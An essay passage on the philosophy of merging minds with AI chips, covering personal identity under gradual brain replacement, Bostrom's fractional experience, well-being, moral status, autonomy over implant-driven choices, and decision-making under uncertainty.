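Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. Over five years, its most ambitious product, Merge, augments all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud. Whether the customer still exists at the end depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

#### Memories and character

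In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological. Memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits connect a person to her future self. She can also be continuous with a much later self through overlapping chains of such connections, even if few of them link the two directly.

Suppose that upgrades change a random 1% of a woman's memories, aims and traits every month. Each month she keeps 99% of what she had the month before, but after 100 months the original part is down to

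0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The chain is unbroken, so she is continuous with her earlier self, though only loosely connected to her. This also happens in ordinary lives. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, point out that a man of eighty may remember nothing of his childhood, yet nobody concludes that the child died. On a psychological view, then, addition and delegation are fairly safe as long as no single change is too drastic.

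If unconscious chips replaced a person's brain, they could preserve all her memories without anyone experiencing them, provided a memory is whatever stores information about the past and guides what someone does. The psychological view would then imply that she had survived without any experience. Someone could avoid this result by counting only the mental states of a conscious being. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, leans towards a psychological view, but writes that if an upload of him had no capacity for consciousness, he would arguably not exist at all, or at best would have a "zombified existence" with much less meaning and value.

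#### The tissue that supports consciousness

Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that a person lasts as long as enough of the same brain survives in working order to support consciousness. Barry Dainton proposed in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008) that a person lasts as long as the capacity for a continuous stream of experience does. He requires only the capacity because people survive dreamless sleep, when the stream itself may stop.

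These two views differ from Parfit's when memory or experience continues without the other. Suppose a faulty implant wiped out the woman's memories and character but left her awake and in pain. McMahan and Dainton would say that she was the one in pain, while a strict psychological view implies that she no longer existed and someone else was suffering. Many people who imagine this happening to them would dread the pain, which is a reason to think that survival depends on more than memories and character.

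McMahan also distinguishes whether people survive from how much reason they have to care about their own future. A woman with very little living tissue left might still exist but have so few mental ties to her future that she has less at stake in it than she once did.

| What makes someone the same person | Addition | Replacement that spares the tissue needed for experience | Replacement of that tissue |
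|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Survives unless changes are too drastic | The same | Survives, if unconscious states can count as hers |
| Enough of the brain that supports consciousness (McMahan) | Survives | Survives | Does not survive |
| Capacity for a stream of experience (Dainton) | Survives | Survives | Does not survive |

Delegation has the same results as addition. The middle column matters most for anyone planning a replacement, because it shows that a person could have a very high digital share and still survive according to all three views.

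#### Replacing 1% a month

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a man's brain every month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 99 months, only 1% of the original brain is left. He gives two arguments that the man, Dave, survives the whole process. The simpler one is that no single replacement of 1% turns Dave into someone else, so a hundred of them don't either. The other is that if Dave stays conscious throughout without a break, there is a single stream of consciousness, and a single stream belongs to a single person.

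Chalmers assumes that the circuits preserve consciousness. If they don't, the stream of consciousness ends at some point, and the argument from a single stream fails. The simpler argument is still available, but being the same person, like being bald, may have no exact boundary. One could reply that Dave survives each step only to a large degree, and so dies gradually. Chalmers doubts this, because the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years and nobody thinks that this slowly kills them. But ordinary turnover leaves living tissue that can still support experience, so the comparison fails if chips cannot support it.

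Chalmers prefers gradual replacement to faster methods, but Wiley and Koene argue that its slowness doesn't affect whether the person survives. They compare it with freezing a brain, scanning it in slices and building an artificial copy. If both procedures end with exactly the same physical object, they write, the two differ only in where the new brain is and how quickly the change took place, and neither difference seems important enough to determine whether the person lives or dies.

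Schneider disagrees in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from *Artificial You*. She describes a novel in which a dying man, Jake Sullivan, has his brain scanned so that he can live on in an android. He then wakes in the scanner, still dying, while the android leaves to live his life. Both have his memories, but only one can be Jake. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, and only the man in the scanner does. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one by one, the patient would stay on such a path. On her account, that makes gradual replacement better than copying, though it doesn't make the chips conscious.

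#### Schneider's two warnings

Schneider gives two warnings about merging with AI. If AI cannot be conscious, someone who replaces the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness ends their life as a conscious being. Even if chips can be conscious, too many changes may leave a different person from the one who chose them. In her 2019 talk *The Future of the Mind*, she describes someone who adds a chip for working memory, then another to connect to the Internet, and so on. She asks at what point this person becomes someone else.

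If chips feel nothing, the warning about consciousness is correct for implants that replace brain tissue, but it gives no reason to avoid implants that only add to it. The warning about identity does cover additions, but how serious it is depends on how fast and how deeply they change someone, and people also change a great deal without implants. According to The Next Web (2019), Schneider wrote in the Financial Times that Neuralink's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind". Neuralink's implant reads signals from living cortex and replaces none of it, so this fear can only apply to much later devices.

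In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, just over 1,000 philosophers answered a question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain. About 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that this would be death, and 27% that it would be survival. Opinion was much closer on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. A teletransported person still has a living brain, so some of the difference probably comes from doubts about whether a digital brain would be conscious. The survey did not ask about replacing only part of a brain or adding to it.

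### Whether there can be less of the same experience

If someone with 0.01 units of working brain still felt anything, it seems natural that she would feel less. She might lose whole kinds of experience, such as sight, or everything might become dimmer. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) describes another possibility, in which every experience feels exactly as it did but there is less of it.

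He begins with two brains in exactly the same state and argues that they have two experiences rather than one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no suffering, and torturing someone would be less bad if an exact copy of their brain state existed in another galaxy. The amount of experience can therefore double while its quality stays the same.

Bostrom then asks what lies between one and two. Assuming a form of functionalism, he imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires and logic gates, and slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every part:

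1. At the start there is one computer and one experience.
2. If the insulation is perfect, there are two computers side by side, each running the program, and two experiences.
3. If the insulation leaks at random, the two halves are partly separate.

Insulating the parts one at a time would instead completely duplicate larger and larger pieces of the experience. But when every part leaks to the same degree, no piece of the experience is more separate than any other. Bostrom thinks the number of experiences might then lie between one and two.

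Unreliable parts produce the same puzzle with a single computer. Suppose that each gate gives the right output 99% of the time. A program of 1,000 steps will run without an error with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about once in 23,000 attempts. Does the lucky run have the experience that a reliable computer would have? Computers with slightly imperfect gates clearly run programs, while a set of coin tosses that happened to match a program's steps would not be running it. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience switches off at some exact level of reliability. He suggests that the amount of it falls smoothly, so that a system could have 0.85 of a mind.

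If a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 but hurts just as much, it is hard to see what could have been reduced. Bostrom answers that there is less pain in the same sense that one person's headache is less pain than two people's identical headaches.

Bostrom's idea of fractional experience gives a new reply to the fading qualia argument when applied to neuron replacement. A patient with half their neurons replaced would still see red as bright red, and only the quantity of the experience would have gone down. The patient would therefore be right about how everything felt. But Bostrom's cases of fractional experience involve leaky insulation and unreliable gates, and a good replacement chip might be more reliable than a neuron. He shows that this kind of fading is conceivable, but not that replacing neurons would cause it.

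The idea also has odd consequences for treatment. If the quantity of experience were proportional to the amount of living tissue, a woman with chronic pain could remove 99% of her pain by having 99% of her brain replaced. She would still say, correctly, that it hurt as much as ever, so few people would call the operation a success. Bostrom acknowledges that there may instead be no fact about whether the experience occurs, as in Mogensen's borderline cases. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* includes among its open questions whether pains of equal intensity can differ in how conscious they are.

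### Whether unfelt work can make a life go better

Suppose a mathematician has wanted for years to see a certain theorem proved, and her digital component proves it while she sleeps, without anyone consciously experiencing the work. Whether the proof makes her life go better depends on what a good life consists of.

On one view, called hedonism or experientialism, only experience makes a life go well or badly. The proof then benefits her only through what it makes her feel, such as her delight when she wakes up. A component with 99 times her brain's output would be worth no more to her than the experiences it led to.

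On a desire view, a life goes well when a person gets what she wants. If she wanted the theorem proved, the component's proof satisfies that desire. If she wanted to prove it herself, her success depends on whether the component is part of her mind or only a tool. Objective-list views hold that certain things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On such a view, the proof might count as her achievement if she had set the problem and guided the work, but it would add little to her knowledge until she understood it.

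In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 53% of philosophers favoured an objective list theory of well-being, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% the view that only experience matters. The survey also asked about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. About 77% would not enter it, and 13% would.

These answers suggest that most philosophers care about more than experience, but they don't show that a life without any experience could go well. A person in Nozick's machine is conscious the whole time but lacks contact with the real world. A fully replaced person whose chips felt nothing would have the opposite problem, because she could raise a daughter and finish a novel without experiencing either.

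If only experience matters, nothing good or bad would happen to this person any more. On a desire view, her earlier wish that someone care for her daughter would still come true, but it is doubtful how much this would benefit her, just as people disagree about whether carrying out a will benefits the dead. Friendship, which appears on most objective lists, may require felt affection. One can also hold that achievement is good for a person only if she can enjoy it. So even people who reject hedonism have strong reasons to regard a complete loss of experience as a disaster for the person.

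The theories disagree more about delegation. If only experience matters, people are better off handing over any task or decision they dislike, such as a tax return. Someone who thinks that using one's own judgement is good in itself would say that a parent loses something by letting a machine decide how to raise their child, even if the machine decided well and the parent enjoyed the free time.

### Moral status without experience

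Something has moral status if how others treat it matters for its own sake. A person who only adds chips to her brain keeps her moral status on any common view, because she has lost nothing. The difficult case is again someone whose chips have replaced all the tissue that supported experience.

If moral status rests on experience, a person whose brain has been fully replaced by unconscious chips can no longer be wronged, even if she still appears to object. Other views also count agency, the ability to form aims and act on them. François Kammerer argued in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022) that if the mind is entirely physical, experience is probably less morally important than it seems, and ethics needs a different basis. Desires and the pursuit of goals are natural candidates. The fully replaced person would have both, at least in the sense that her chips would direct her behaviour towards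 the same ends as before, so destroying her would still frustrate someone's plans.

Many philosophers who think the mind is physical would reject Kammerer's first step. A toothache seems bad because of how it feels, and it is hard to believe that pain would matter less if we discovered it was physical.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers imagines conscious beings, whom he calls Vulcans, who see and think but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He argues that killing one for a trivial convenience would clearly be wrong, so moral status does not require the ability to suffer. The example counts against basing moral status on pleasure and pain alone. People sometimes take it as support for the agency view, but the Vulcans are conscious, so it leaves open whether a being with no experience at all would have moral status.

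Ordinary cases are not much help in deciding whether experience or self-awareness gives an adult moral status. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics considers a computer mind that is self-aware and sophisticated but has no experience. It points out that standard accounts start from healthy human adults, who have both. People have never had to choose between the two.

Making moral status a matter of degree creates further problems. If status rose with agency, a woman with 99 extra units of digital work might count for more than her neighbour. If it fell with Bostrom's quantity of experience, the pain of a patient with half her brain replaced would count for half as much as anyone else's. Few people accept either result. Adults already differ greatly in intelligence, yet most people think they have equal status. A threshold would preserve this equality, since everyone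 above it would count the same.

In practice, others could not tell whether a partly replaced person still felt anything. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partial replacements who behave normally, the idea that they are zombies, who feel nothing, will seem like the idea that people of another ethnicity or gender are zombies. This is a prediction about what people will believe, and they could be wrong. Still, there is a good reason to treat such people as having full status: wrongly treating a conscious person as a thing would be a terrible mistake, while being kind to a zombie would usually do little harm.

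### Whose choice it is

Suppose a component helps a man choose between two jobs. It scores each from 0 to 10 for pay and free time, weights the scores, and sends his brain a strong preference for the higher-scoring job. That job then feels right to him, but he doesn't experience the calculation that produced the feeling.

| | Pay | Free time | Total with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
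|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Job B | 5 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The choice is not someone else's just because he didn't feel the calculation. People already make many decisions this way. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and people often act out of habit. We generally treat such judgements and actions as the person's own. We even hold people responsible for things they never consciously decided. The philosopher Angela Smith gave the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday, which seems to call for an apology even though nobody chooses to forget.

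Where the weights came from matters more. Suppose the component learned weights of 0.3 and 0.7 from years of the man's decisions. The resulting preference for Job B reflects what he cares about, much as the nurse's hunch reflects her experience. Now suppose the component's maker, which earns a commission on high salaries, changes the weights overnight to 0.8 and 0.2. He wakes up wanting Job A. Both calculations are unconscious, but the changed preference serves the company's aims.

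John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that people are responsible for their actions when those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The component with the man's own weights could meet both conditions if he understood roughly how it worked and accepted responsibility for its choices. The altered component also responds to reasons, but he never accepted the change.

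Advertising and upbringing also shape what people want without their agreement, so the contrast with natural intuition is not absolute. But a habit usually forms slowly through a person's own actions, and they can work against it once they notice it. A company could change a component in every user's head at once. In *Cyborg Mind*, MacKellar (2019) warns that a direct link to the brain might give outside powers abusive access to a person's inner life, and notes that people may judge a technology's benefits by who remains in control.

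The man's own approval would be a poor safeguard. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. In many of the other cases they gave reasons for preferring a face they had not picked. If the component's maker changed it so that the man gave more weight to money, he might sincerely explain why money had always mattered to him.

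Neil Levy's 2014 book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* argues that people are fully responsible only if they are aware of the facts that make their action right or wrong. A component that delivered only a feeling would leave its user without those facts. As a partial remedy, it could also report that Job A paid more but left little time for his children, so that he could weigh this himself and overrule the preference. But the report would have to be accurate, and a brain that received thousands of such reports a day could not check many of them.

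Responsibility for harm could then fall on more than one party. If the man knew that his component made reckless financial decisions and left it running, he would be to blame, like someone who drives after ignoring a warning about their eyesight. If a hidden update had made the component reckless, the company would bear most of the blame. It would not matter much in either case whether anyone had felt the decision being made.

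### Deciding without knowing whether the components feel anything

People facing a real decision would not know whether the components were unconscious or supported experience, so they would have to allow for both possibilities. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about what a person is. They provisionally advise people to avoid enhancements that replace the brain's material and to prefer biological ones.

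For a healthy person this advice is sensible, because an addition could provide much of the same benefit. A replacement would have to offer something an addition could not, such as escape from an ageing brain. Even so, the decision might not feel free. D. Scott Phoenix, a speaker at the TED 2026 conference, predicted that people would resist brain chips for a while, as they had resisted smartphones, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (article reposted by Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). A replaced part of the brain would probably be harder to give up than a smartphone if the person regretted the choice. Schneider argues that individuals and the wider culture, not AI companies, should decide the future shape of the mind.

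#### What reversibility protects

Imagine a woman with 40 years to live who thinks there is a 30% chance that a replacement would end some part of her experience. If the operation is permanent, her expected loss is

0.3 × 40 = 12 years

of that part. Suppose instead that surgeons can keep her tissue alive and reconnect it, and that researchers will settle the question in ten years. She would then switch back if the news was bad, and her expected loss would be 0.3 × 10 = 3 years.

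But she would save those nine years only if the evidence arrived, and it might not, given the problems with the proposed tests. Without it, she would have no new reason to switch back, so the expected loss would be 12 years even if she could.

Reversibility protects better against problems people can detect, such as a badly made chip, a company that goes out of business, or a hacker. It also requires more than leaving the old tissue in the skull. Nobody knows whether the sleep-like cortex of a hemispherotomy patient would recover if surgeons could reconnect it. People who delegate a task to AI need to keep practising it if they want to be able to go back to doing it themselves. The Polish doctors might have kept more of their skill by doing some examinations without the AI.

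#### Which tissue to keep

Choosing the order of replacement carefully could reduce the risk further. The cerebellum would be relatively safe to replace first, since it probably adds little experience. Replacing it would bring the digital share to about 80% by number of neurons. The signalling step in the hippocampus that the memory prosthesis imitates is another candidate for early replacement. The upper brainstem, the thalamus, and the front and back of the cortex would come last, because at least one serious theory or experiment links each to experience.

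A cautious person might never replace one hemisphere, its thalamus and the brainstem, which are enough for a conscious life. Wiley and Koene note that when someone loses the other hemisphere, doctors and family simply say that the patient survived. But someone who replaced a hemisphere with unconscious chips could still lose half of what they saw.

If Mogensen's holistic account of experience is right, the order in which tissue is replaced would do little to protect the person, and the proportion left alive would matter instead. A plan that keeps most of the cortex alive does well on both accounts. Replacing tissue slowly may not help a person survive if Wiley and Koene are right, but it would leave more chances to stop if something went visibly wrong.

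#### What refusing would cost a patient

The advice to avoid replacement is much harder to accept for someone who is ill. MacKellar notes that people generally accept brain interfaces as therapy, and that for completely paralysed people the advantages may well outweigh the risks. Replacing tissue is also easier to justify in a disease such as Alzheimer's, because the patient will lose the tissue anyway, as with a tumour.

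Even unconscious chips could protect a patient's experience indirectly, by sending healthy parts of her brain the signals they needed. She might go on recognising her husband and following a conversation, and she would feel whatever her remaining tissue could support. Once little of that tissue was left, her family might be unable to tell whether she still felt anything. She might still want the treatment if she cared more about her children having a parent than about remaining conscious herself.

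Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, opens with a patient dying after a car crash. The doctors can upload the patient's mind to a computer that would control a new body, or attempt a dangerous transplant of the living brain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transplant works 40% of the time and the upload works technically 95% of the time. If the patient gives a 70% chance to the upload being conscious, and a 50% chance to a conscious upload being the same person, the chance of surviving with experience through the upload is

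0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 33%.

The transplant is the better choice. If it worked only one time in five, the upload would be better, despite a two-in-three chance that the patient would not survive it as a conscious person.
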